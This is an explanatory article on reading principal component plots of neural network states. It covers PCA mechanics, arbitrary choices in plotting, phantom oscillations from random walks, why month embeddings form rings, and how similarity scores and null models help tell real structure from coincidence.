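# When a principal component plot of a neural network resembles something in the world: telling real correspondence from coincidence

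## What a principal component plot shows, and three claims that can be made from it

A neural network turns an input into an output layer by layer, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers. A language model holds one such list for every position in the text. The list is the network state at that layer, also called an "activation vector", and it often has thousands of entries, too many to look at directly. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique dating to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, reduces each list to two or three numbers, which a researcher can plot as a dot. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the states of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

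The points in a principal component plot sometimes resemble something familiar. For example, a network's internal states for the names of the months fall on a ring in calendar order, and other plots have reminded researchers of maps, graphs or recordings from animal brains. The resemblance can come from something the network has learned and uses. It can also come from simple regularities in the data, from the way PCA works, or from a researcher trying many plots and keeping the best one. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what PCA computes.

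### From states to dots

Stack the states as rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows (one per input) and $d$ columns (one per number in the state). Centring comes first: subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Call the result $X_c$. The covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\,X_c^\top X_c$$

records how every pair of columns varies together. For any direction $a$ of length 1, the variance of the data along $a$ is $a^\top S a$. The first principal component (PC) is the direction that makes this as large as possible, and a short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, which Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, go through, shows that it must satisfy

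$$S a = \lambda a .$$

The first component $a_1$ is therefore an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the variance along it. Each later component $a_k$ is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total variance, $\lambda_k / (\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$. The plot shows a state $x$ as a dot with coordinates $(x-\bar{x})^\top a_1$ and $(x-\bar{x})^\top a_2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean state.

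A principal component plot projects the states onto the plane that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the states and their projections. The method guarantees nothing else about the picture. The components depend only on the covariance $S$, so any two datasets with the same covariance have the same components, however different they are otherwise. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this with a single round blob, a mixture of several blobs and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have identical principal components.

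The number of states also limits the number of components. After centring, $n$ states span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so twelve months, with one state each, give at most eleven components no matter how wide the network is.

### What is arbitrary, and what the analyst picks

If $a$ solves the eigenvector equation, so does $-a$. The choice of left or right, and of up or down, is therefore arbitrary in the plot, and two software packages can produce mirror-image plots of the same data.

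When two eigenvalues are equal, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane captures the same variance, so the plot can be rotated freely. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that, under an idealised symmetry of the text, the components for a cyclic concept come in sine and cosine pairs of equal variance, so any month could appear at the top of the ring. In real text, the pairs are less equal. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), word vectors for the months, built from 17 million words of Wikipedia, have leading eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, followed by 0.88 and 0.76. Nguyen and Holmes (2019) warn in *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction* that when eigenvalues nearly coincide, a slight change in a single observation can produce completely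 different components. The plane these components span together is still meaningful, but an interpretation of one of them alone, such as "this axis is winter against summer", may not hold in a new sample.

The scaling of the axes can change the shape a plot appears to show. The same eigenvalues, 2.17 and 1.59, make the month ring an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide, but plotting software that fills a square panel will round it into a circle. Nguyen and Holmes recommend giving one unit the same length on both axes, and show simulated data in which a square plot suggests the wrong clusters.

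A plot's shape also depends on which components it shows. In the Wikipedia example, components 3 and 4 of the same twelve vectors form a second circle, on which the calendar runs round twice and January lands near July. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found rings of weekdays and months inside language models, but usually had to plot the second component against the third, because the first was an "intensity" direction that set the radius of the ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component was almost entirely clock time and the weekday ring lay in components 2 and 3, so a default plot of the first two would have missed it.

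Averaging also changes the plot. Researchers often replace the raw states with class means, each of which is the average state over all occurrences of one word. In the clock-time experiment, averaging each weekday over the hours would cancel the clock-time spread and move the ring into the first components. The explained variance would then describe seven averages rather than the states the network computes with. Gupta and colleagues build their ring in the usual way, by averaging over prompts and then fitting a smooth closed curve through the seven means. The curve between the means is interpolation rather than data.

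The choice of layer and scaling can matter more than everything above. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports the first two components' joint share of the variance at four depths of one language model: 59.5% in layer 0, 94.3% in layer 12, 74.4% in layer 18 and 52.4% in layer 33. Most of the layer 12 figure came from the first component, which had 92.2% of the variance and correlated at 0.99995 with the length of the state vector. After the researchers rescaled all states to equal length, its share dropped to 26.1%. A high explained variance can mean only that something uninteresting varies a lot, and this happens outside neural networks too. In Jolliffe and Cadima's analysis of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first component, with 78.8% of the variance, is overall size, and the more informative differences in shape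 appear in the second.

### Ninety-five per cent of the variance and a missing feature

Suppose the states carry three independent features $f_1, f_2, f_3$ with variances 80, 15 and 5, each along its own direction, with the three directions at right angles:

$$x = f_1 u_1 + f_2 u_2 + f_3 u_3, \qquad S = 80\,u_1u_1^\top + 15\,u_2u_2^\top + 5\,u_3u_3^\top .$$

The principal components are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, in that order. The first two explain 95% of the variance, well above the 70% that Jolliffe and Cadima mention as a common cut-off. But a plot of them shows nothing of the third feature, $f_3$, so two states that differ only in $f_3$ appear as the same point.

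Yet $f_3$ is easy to recover, because $u_3^\top x$ equals $f_3$ exactly. If we add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, this readout becomes $f_3$ plus noise, and the signal's share of its variance is $5/(5+\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ that is 99%. If $f_3$ is a yes-or-no feature with values of about $\pm 2.24$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, so a threshold at zero is ten standard deviations from either value and misreadings almost never happen. At $\sigma^2 = 5$ the signal's share falls to half, so easy recovery depends on the noise being small.

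Noise affects the first two components' share of the variance much more than it affects how well features can be read from the state. In a state of 4,096 numbers, adding noise of variance 0.05 in each direction raises the total variance from 100 to about 305, and the first two components' share falls from 95% to 31%. All three features remain as readable as before. So a low percentage doesn't discredit a plot, though it may be a warning. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, has a plot whose two components together hold 18% of the variance. The digits form visible clusters, but the plot doesn't show the finer structure that nonlinear methods reveal.

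*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* gives a real example of the missing feature. The researchers gave a network material under four labels, and the plots never separated the four into stable clusters. A linear probe (a linear map fitted from states to a known quantity) still distinguished coherent from incoherent material with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18, and predicted the model's own eventual verdict at 0.92 at layer 17. Later layers can multiply a low-variance direction by a large weight, and we can't tell from $S$ whether they do.

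PCA can also blend separate features. If two independent features have equal variance $v$ and their directions meet at 60 degrees, the principal components lie along the sum and the difference of those directions, with variances $1.5v$ and $0.5v$, and neither component matches a feature. Barez and colleagues criticise PCA for assuming that variance lines up with the features of interest and for forcing right angles on features that in practice overlap. They report that PCA did worse than most baselines in recent benchmarks on detecting concepts and on steering a model's behaviour, although it sometimes beats newer methods at locating where a network stores a piece of information. They still recommend it as a baseline and for small-scale work, which seems about right.

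Curved shapes are a further difficulty because they take up more components than they have dimensions. A ring, for example, is one-dimensional but needs two components. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, describes recordings from rat brain cells whose activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. The surface is two-dimensional, but PCA needs about six components to capture it.

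### Resemblance, correspondence, use

Go back to the ring of months, and suppose a researcher publishes the plot. Three different claims could stand under it.

Resemblance is only the observation that the dots look like a calendar. It is true as soon as someone sees it, and you can't tell from it how many other plots that person looked at. Engels and colleagues found their rings in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, through a systematic search. At that stage they trained no probe to detect months. They took a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each state from a few directions chosen from a large set, sorted its directions into 1,000 clusters, and scored two-dimensional projections of each cluster. The month cluster ranked 28th. They state openly that the published figure shows the components in which the circle is clearest. A search like this is a good way to find candidates.

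Correspondence is a match closer than a stated null model produces. A null model is a precise statement of how the data would look if the claimed structure were absent. For the months, the simplest null model is that the twelve names are attached to the twelve dots at random. Twelve dots around a centre can follow one another in 11!, or 39,916,800, different orders. Two of these are the calendar (clockwise and anticlockwise), so the months fall in calendar order by chance about once in 20 million tries. Weekdays are much weaker evidence, because seven dots have only 720 orders and the chance of a match is one in 360. The null model also has to account for how many plots were searched. A researcher who checks four pairs of components at each of 32 layers looks at 128 plots, and if these were independent, the chance that at least one would show the weekdays in perfect order would be 30%.

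Beating random labels rules out only luck. Karkada and colleagues found the month ring in simple word embeddings, which are trained only on how often words occur near each other. The ring appears there because months close together in the year also turn up together in text. So the ring in a large language model does correspond to the calendar, but it can't by itself rule out a stricter null model in which the network's states reflect only word counts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing findings against explicit alternatives like this one. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics falsely detected social emotions in a dead fish, and it reports that several popular analyses give plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights.

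A further claim is that the network uses the matching structure, meaning that its output depends on it. The months can form a ring even in a model that does not use it or may not. Engels and colleagues asked three models 144 questions such as what month is four months from January. GPT-2 has the ring but got only 10 right, while guessing among the twelve months would average 12. Llama 3 8B got 143 and Mistral 7B got 125. In these two models, replacing a month's position on the ring with another month's shifted the answers accordingly. In the early layers, the effect was almost as strong as that of replacing the entire state.

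That does not prove that the models add months by turning around a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition. For six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The ring is present at the word "August", but there is no reliable ring at the place and layer where the sum happens. Both findings can be true if the ring helps to convey which month the question names but plays no part in the addition. A claim that a network uses a shape should therefore name the step in which it does so. Gupta and colleagues likewise separate the geometry that researchers observe from the computation they infer from it.

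### Putting a number on the match

The claim that a plot looks like a ring is hard to test, so researchers compute a score for the resemblance. Let $X$ hold the states for $n$ items and $Y$ the external structure for the same items in the same order, both centred. For the months, $Y$ could be twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. It could also be a brain recording or the states of another network.

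Procrustes alignment rotates and reflects one set of points to lie as close as possible to the other and measures what is left over:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Position and orientation drop out, and so does overall size if the researcher also allows rescaling. Actual distances between points still count.

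Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids alignment altogether. It takes the table of distances between all pairs of items in each system (66 distances for twelve months) and correlates the two tables:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(\text{distances in } X,\ \text{distances in } Y\big).$$

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that when $\rho$ is a rank correlation, as is common, only the order of the distances matters, not their absolute size. Some studies instead use an ordinary correlation, which is also affected by the spacing of the distances, so RSA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

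Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is high when pairs of items with a large inner product in one system also have one in the other, and it stays the same under rotation and uniform rescaling. Low-variance directions barely affect it. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) rewrites CKA as a sum of overlaps between the components of the two systems, each weighted by the components' eigenvalues. Between the three-feature network and a second network that has only the first two features, CKA is 0.998. If the second network has only the first feature, CKA is still 0.981. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the Procrustes distance into a score by dividing it by the size of $Y$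 and subtracting the result from 1. The same two comparisons score 0.77 and 0.50.

A similarity score of 0.77 does not by itself show whether a match is good. Gröger and colleagues call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", and the baseline is the range of scores that a null model gives. A high score also does not show that the network uses the ring. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the inner products among each system's states. Those inner products can be the same whether later layers amplify the ring or cancel it.

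Another safeguard is to test any fitted map on held-out data, which are items kept out of the fitting and used only for testing. This is needed because twelve states in general position span eleven dimensions, so some linear map always sends them exactly onto a perfect calendar ring, and another sends them onto a perfect ring in alphabetical order. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses five-fold cross-validation for Procrustes and other fitted measures. This splits the items into five parts, fits on four, scores on the fifth, and averages over the five choices. For the months, one could fit the map on eleven and check where it places December. If the states really follow the calendar, December should fall between November and January. A map fitted to the alphabetical ring would almost certainly fail to place December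 between August and February, its alphabetical neighbors.

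## Mathematical results: shapes that ordinary data produce

Shuffling the month labels destroys their order completely, so a plot that fits the real labels better than shuffled ones shows only that the order matters, which is already clear for many series. A network's weights change a little at a time during training, and its internal states tend to be similar for neighbouring years or towns. PCA produces arches, loops and waves from this kind of similarity alone. The simplest example is a random walk, for which a short calculation predicts the whole plot.

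### The random walk

Researchers often visualize training by saving a network's weights at many moments, running PCA on them and plotting the path along the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot looks like when the weights follow a random walk. Here the rows of $X$ are moments in training and the columns are weights, but the calculation also applies to network states in any order.

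In a random walk, each state is the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad x_0 = 0 .$$

The $n$ steps $\xi_t$ are independent and have mean zero. They lie in a space of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ much larger than $n$, and we choose units so that each has a length of about 1. Two random directions in such a large space are almost exactly at right angles, so each step takes the walk farther from all its earlier positions.

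Put the steps in the rows of a matrix $R$, and let $D$ be the matrix with 1 along the diagonal and $-1$ just below it. The definition of the walk then reads $DX = R$, and so

$$XX^\top = D^{-1}RR^\top D^{-\top} \approx (D^\top D)^{-1},$$

because $RR^\top$ holds the inner products between steps, which are close to 1 for a step with itself and close to 0 otherwise. The table $XX^\top$ has one row and one column per moment. Its entry for moments $s$ and $t$ is roughly the smaller of the two numbers, which is how many steps the two states have in common. After centring, this table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $X_c^\top X_c$, and its eigenvectors are, up to scale, the coordinates that PCA plots. So we only need its eigenvectors, and they are easiest to find from the inverse:

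$$D^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & & \\ -1 & 2 & \ddots & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & -1 \\ & & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Away from the corners, each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. A table in which this holds all the way round, with the last row running on into the first, is called circulant, and the eigenvectors of every circulant table are sine and cosine waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein rely on a known theorem that the corners matter less and less as a table like this one grows. We can also check an interior row directly. For a wave of any frequency $\omega$,

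$$2\cos\omega t - \cos\omega(t-1) - \cos\omega(t+1) = 2(1-\cos\omega)\cos\omega t ,$$

so multiplying by the table returns the same wave, only rescaled. The ends decide which frequencies can occur. Once centring has removed the dependence on the starting point, the waves must be flat at both ends, which leaves $\omega = \pi k/n$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The first component is half a wave across the whole series, the second is a full wave, and the third is a wave and a half.

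The eigenvalues of the centred table are the inverses of the factors above:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Their sum is close to $n^2/6$, and dividing by it gives the explained variance of component $k$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component therefore explains 60.8% of the variance and the second 15.2%. Together they explain 76.0%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. The common cut-off of 70% does not rule out a walk without any structure. The effect also appears in short series. For a walk of only twelve steps, the exact eigenvalues give 61.6% and 15.7%.

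The arch follows from a school identity. The coordinate of state $t$ on component $k$ is $A_k\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with an amplitude $A_k$ proportional to $1/k$. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the first two coordinates. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ and $A_2 = A_1/2$,

$$p_2 = \frac{p_1^2}{A_1} - \frac{A_1}{2}.$$

The second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns at the midpoint of the series. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, which are the figures a point traces when its two coordinates each oscillate at a fixed frequency. Plotting the third component against the first gives an S on its side, and plotting the third against the second gives a loop that crosses itself.

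At that crossing, the plot puts the states one sixth and five sixths of the way along the walk in the same spot. In the full space, the states of a random walk at steps $s$ and $t$ are $\sqrt{|s-t|}$ apart, so in a walk of 1,000 steps these two are about 26 units apart, and the start and the end are about 32 units apart. A reader who took the loop for a return to an earlier state would be mistaken, because the two states are 82% as far apart as the start and the end.

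Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the predicted waves mostly matched the simulated ones to within the thickness of the plotted line. The result holds for steps from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The waves also appear when the walk has momentum, meaning that each step partly repeats the last. A pull towards a centre eventually breaks the pattern. If the pull at each step is 0.01% of the distance to the centre, 1,000 steps look almost exactly like a walk with no pull. At 0.1% the difference becomes visible, and at 10% the curves are unrecognisable, because states stay similar for only a small fraction of the series.

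They also looked at a real training run of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. Its path in the middle of training looked very much like a random walk. The main difference was that the first component accounted for a larger share of the variance, which suggests that the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. The network learned to recognise images along the way, so the resemblance doesn't mean that training is random. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online essay on the same mathematics, adds that walks with momentum or slowly changing steps produce other shapes. It recommends a "blanket suspicion" of pretty PCA plots to anyone looking for consistent large-scale behaviour.

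### Smooth series and smooth maps

The random walk is one member of a much larger family. Suppose only that the similarity of two states depends on how far apart they are in the series, so that the table of inner products has entries $C(s-t)$. Multiply this table by a wave:

$$\sum_t C(s-t)\,e^{i\omega t} = \Big(\sum_u C(u)\,e^{-i\omega u}\Big)\,e^{i\omega s}.$$

Multiplying the table by the wave gives the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. The equation is exact for a series that closes on itself and approximate for a long open one. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a plain-language explanation, describes this in terms of signal processing. Multiplying by such a table is a convolution, and convolutions do not mix pure frequencies.

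The eigenvalue measures how much of the frequency $\omega$ the similarity function contains. If the states change smoothly, $C$ has a broad peak and consists mostly of low frequencies, so the slow waves come first. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn named this result, in which the components oscillate even when nothing in the data does. In a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording trace the observation to studies of photographs in the early 1990s, where PCA on smooth images also gave Fourier waves.

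The arch also has a simple geometric explanation. If states were evenly spaced along a straight line, the distance between any two would grow in proportion to their separation in the sequence. In a random walk, distance grows only as the square root of that separation, and in many smooth series it levels off because items far apart are already as unlike as they can be. A path with such distances has to bend, and the bend appears in the second component.

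The same holds for places on a map. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, studied grids on which every position is equivalent and related the components to the waves that fit the grid. Take a rectangular region of length $L$ and width $W$, and let the similarity of two places fall with the distance between them. The first component is half a wave along the length. The second is either half a wave across the width or a full wave along the length, whichever has the longer wavelength. If $L$ is less than $2W$, the first two components are therefore the two directions of the map, and a plot of the places looks like the region with its edges squeezed. If $L$ is more than $2W$, the plot is an arch.

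We should therefore expect a map in a principal component plot of any quantity, such as rainfall, that varies smoothly over an area no more than twice as long as it is wide. Hydrologists call the problem domain dependence, meaning that the component patterns come mainly from the spatial domain itself. Lehr and Hohenbrink (2025), in *An illustrative introduction to the domain dependence of spatial principal component patterns*, report that it has had little recognition in hydrology, although hydrologists have long used PCA on measurements from many sites.

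### Small shifts in time

A different mechanism produces extra components from data that have only one. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works it out in an appendix, for recordings from brain cells. Imagine that every neuron $i$ responds with the same bump of activity $z(t)$, scaled by its own factor $a_i$. The responses then differ only in size, and one component describes them completely. But experimenters often pool neurons from different sessions, and an animal doesn't react at exactly the same moment each time. Neuron $i$ therefore has its own small shift $\tau_i$. A Taylor expansion gives

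$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i\, z'(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i\tau_i^2\, z''(t).$$

The first term is the original component. The second has a new pattern across neurons, $a_i\tau_i$, and its time course is the derivative of the bump. If the shifts average zero and are unrelated to the $a_i$, this pattern is nearly at right angles to the first, so PCA lists it as a separate component. The third term adds a time course close to the second derivative. The appendix was a response to recordings from a working-memory task, in which the second and third components of the animals' decision signal closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The researchers considered these two components likely artefacts.

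For a bell-shaped bump in a long recording, the second component has about $\sigma_\tau^2/2w^2$ times the variance of the first, where $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $w$ that of the bump. With shifts of 50 milliseconds and a bump of 200, this is only about 3%, but a plot that stretches each axis to fill the panel makes the two components look equally important. Because the derivative $z'$ changes from positive to negative as the bump $z$ peaks, the path of $z$ against $z'$ is a single loop that starts and ends at the origin. A population with a single shared response therefore appears to rotate, which is one reason for the dispute over rotations in motor cortex.

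Shifts between repetitions of an experiment have the same effect as shifts between neurons. In *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*, Williams found that small shifts from trial to trial introduce "illusory dimensions", and examined the problem in retinal cells, among others.

When the shifts are large, PCA produces pure waves again. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers and repeated each five times to get a jagged vector of 250 entries. He then made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping the entries around from one end to the other. PCA on the copies gave sines and cosines, although the original vector looked nothing like a wave. Random shifting makes all positions equivalent, so the covariance between two entries depends only on the gap between them. The original vector affects how much variance each wave explains, and therefore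 the order of the waves, but not their shape.

### Why the months must form a ring

The same algebra explains the ring of months, though here the conclusion is quite different. Karkada and colleagues start from word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together in a text, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. The quantity that matters is how far the pair exceeds chance:

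$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The table entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when words $i$ and $j$ are unrelated, positive when they appear together more often than chance, and never below $-2$. Earlier work had shown that training such embeddings comes close to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce this table, $w_i\cdot w_j \approx M_{ij}$. The match is exact if the vectors have enough dimensions and the table meets a technical condition, which the paper later relaxes.

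Now suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. January and March are then related exactly as June and August are. Since December is followed by January, the 12-by-12 table is truly circulant, with no corners to explain away, and its eigenvectors are exact waves around the year. All but the fastest come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. The slowest pair gives month $m$ the coordinates

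$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_1}{12}}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\Big),$$

and these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. The embedding must contain this ring unless $\lambda_1$ happens to be zero. The ring comes first in the plot if months attract each other less the further apart they are. For the exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues found in Wikipedia, theory puts the variance of the first ring at between one and four times that of the second, on which the calendar runs round twice. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia month vectors in the previous section give a ratio of about 2.3.

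The theory also covers series with ends, such as historical years, for which the predicted curve is an open arch with a wave count that isn't a whole number. The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow this curve closely, apart from local kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear where the assumption that years are interchangeable fails, because Wikipedia has so many articles on the war years. For US states, the pattern is slow waves across the map, both in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google.

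"May" is another irregularity. It is also a common verb, so its word vector lies off the ring, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components for the word vectors. Gemma showed the same distortion at every layer when the input was only the month's name. The distortion faded from layer to layer when the input was "The month of the year is May". A language model can thus use context to correct a word statistic, which makes its ring rounder than the one in the statistics.

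### Blanking out the months

If the ring comes from how often months occur together, it should disappear when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all the month-by-month entries in the table to 0, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would be harsher, since pairs that never co-occur have $M_{ij} = -2$. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

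The months still formed a ring in the right order, again with May left out. The inner products between the month vectors were even close to the entries the researchers had erased.

Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with August, so a month's place in the year can be inferred from the words that occur with it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without any month-to-month counts. The ring appeared, but it did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

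The ring survives because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, the number of words that vary with the season, while the erased block has 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. The block's effect on the leading waves therefore becomes small as $N$ grows. In the idealised theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would still reproduce the zeros and lose the ring, but a smaller embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, which include the seasons.

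Given this result, a fair "word counts only" null model of the ring has to include the whole vocabulary, because controlling only for how often the months are mentioned together isn't enough. Such a model will produce the ring by itself.

### Real geometry with a statistical origin

Nearly the same equation produces the arch of a random walk and the ring of months. The arch is an artefact because it gives a false impression of the full space, while the ring is real because the impression it gives is accurate.

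If the entries in the month table depend only on the interval between months, the squared distance between two month vectors is $2C(0) - 2C(\text{interval})$. December is then exactly as close to January as June is to July in the full space, so the year really does form a closed loop. A random walk also appears to form a loop in components 2 and 3, but the distances in the full space contradict this, as with the two states 26 units apart. Checking a few such distances takes a minute and doesn't depend on PCA.

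New data would also separate the two cases. PCA on a second random walk gives the same arch, but in different directions, so almost nothing remains of the second walk when we project it onto the first walk's components. If a network's states for the months lie on a ring, the states for months in new sentences should fall near the same ring in the same plane.

The walk's plot is also partly accurate, since the states lie in order and neighbours are close to each other. But the process does not turn in the middle, return, or oscillate, as the plot might suggest. Similarly, the arch in the plot of historical years correctly reflects that distant years become equally unlike each other, but it would be a mistake to conclude that 1700 is becoming similar to 2020.

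The ring of months has a statistical origin, and a table of word counts has the same geometry without performing any calculation, so the ring alone does not show that a network uses it to calculate.

### The signature, and two replies

Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has one frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. Plotting each component separately against the known order of the items, instead of against another component, makes this pattern visible. In a random walk, component $k$ crosses zero $k$ times, and the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9. In a cyclic series, the frequencies come in pairs. The test requires a known order, so it doesn't work for a cloud of unrelated items.

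A plot that matches the signature may still be meaningful. The months, for example, match it perfectly. But a match shows that smoothness or symmetry is enough to produce the picture, so anyone who claims more needs other evidence.

If a network first approaches one solution and later leaves it for another, its training path has a real corner, and PCA will draw an arch with a turn at that corner. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to predict numbers from a few examples of a linear rule. Networks that saw few different rules in training memorised them. Those that saw many learned ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Networks in between, with about 16 to 128 rules, first moved towards the general method and then moved away from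 it, so their paths bend on the plot.

The researchers point out that a random walk would bend too, so turning points are not necessarily meaningful. They trust theirs because a measurement that doesn't use PCA supports it. The networks' error on new rules reached its minimum when the second component turned, which was after about 2,600 of 150,000 training steps for 16 rules and after 14,700 for 128 rules. A turn away from the midpoint would not have been convincing without this measurement, because a random walk with shrinking steps also turns early. The curves also differed noticeably depending on whether the saved moments of training were evenly spaced or concentrated near the start.

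Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, argue that the structure they found departs from the phantom pattern. They trained networks on 3,363 atomic nuclei to predict properties including the binding energy, which holds the nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned vector, and in the first three principal components the vectors for successive numbers wound along a helix. This is a reason for caution, because three phantom waves also produce a twisted curve in three dimensions.

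Their best evidence is that the third component separates even proton numbers from odd ones. This component changes sign at every step, so it is the highest-frequency wave possible. In a random walk with 118 states, one for each proton number, that wave is the last component and has about 0.01% of the variance. Smoothness therefore can't explain why it ranks third, but proton pairing can, because it makes nuclei with even proton numbers more tightly bound. The separation was also clearer in networks that performed better on nuclei outside their training data.

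Because the helix is smooth, the case for it has to rest on other findings, which are weaker. Kitouni and colleagues kept only the leading components, set the rest to zero and found that the networks still predicted well. They take this to mean that the components are meaningful, but a smooth phantom curve would pass the same test, since a few slow waves can reconstruct any smooth curve. They also report that the helix appeared only in networks that predicted binding energy. This rules out a pattern that every training run would produce, though it is possible that this task makes the vectors smoother. A more informative test was to fit a helix to the most helix-like stretch of the plot and alter it. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. This shows that the output depends on the curve, but not what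 gave the curve its shape.

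## Controlled experiments: what the leading components hide and what they exaggerate

A feature that accounts for 5% of the variance can be missing from a principal component plot even though it is easy to read from the states. The three-feature network in the first section showed this, but its variances were invented. To find out whether training distributes variance this unevenly, researchers need a network whose features they know in advance.

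### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output specific features of their inputs. In the basic experiment, a small network receives a list of several dozen zeros and ones and outputs two features. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd or even. The remaining inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network computes both correctly on lists it has never seen. Each feature determines exactly one output, so both matter equally to what the network does.

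The states come from the last hidden layer, which holds 64 numbers and feeds directly into the two outputs. To measure how much variance a feature accounts for, the researchers predicted the states from the feature by linear regression and computed

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - W f\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

where $x$ is the centred state, $f$ is the value of the feature and $W$ is the best linear fit. This is the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts the feature from the states and would find both features here without error. According to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later paper about the same experiments, the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%.

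A plot of the first two components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Odd and even sums are mixed together in both clusters. From this plot alone, the network would seem only to copy an input. The odd and even sums separate only along the third component.

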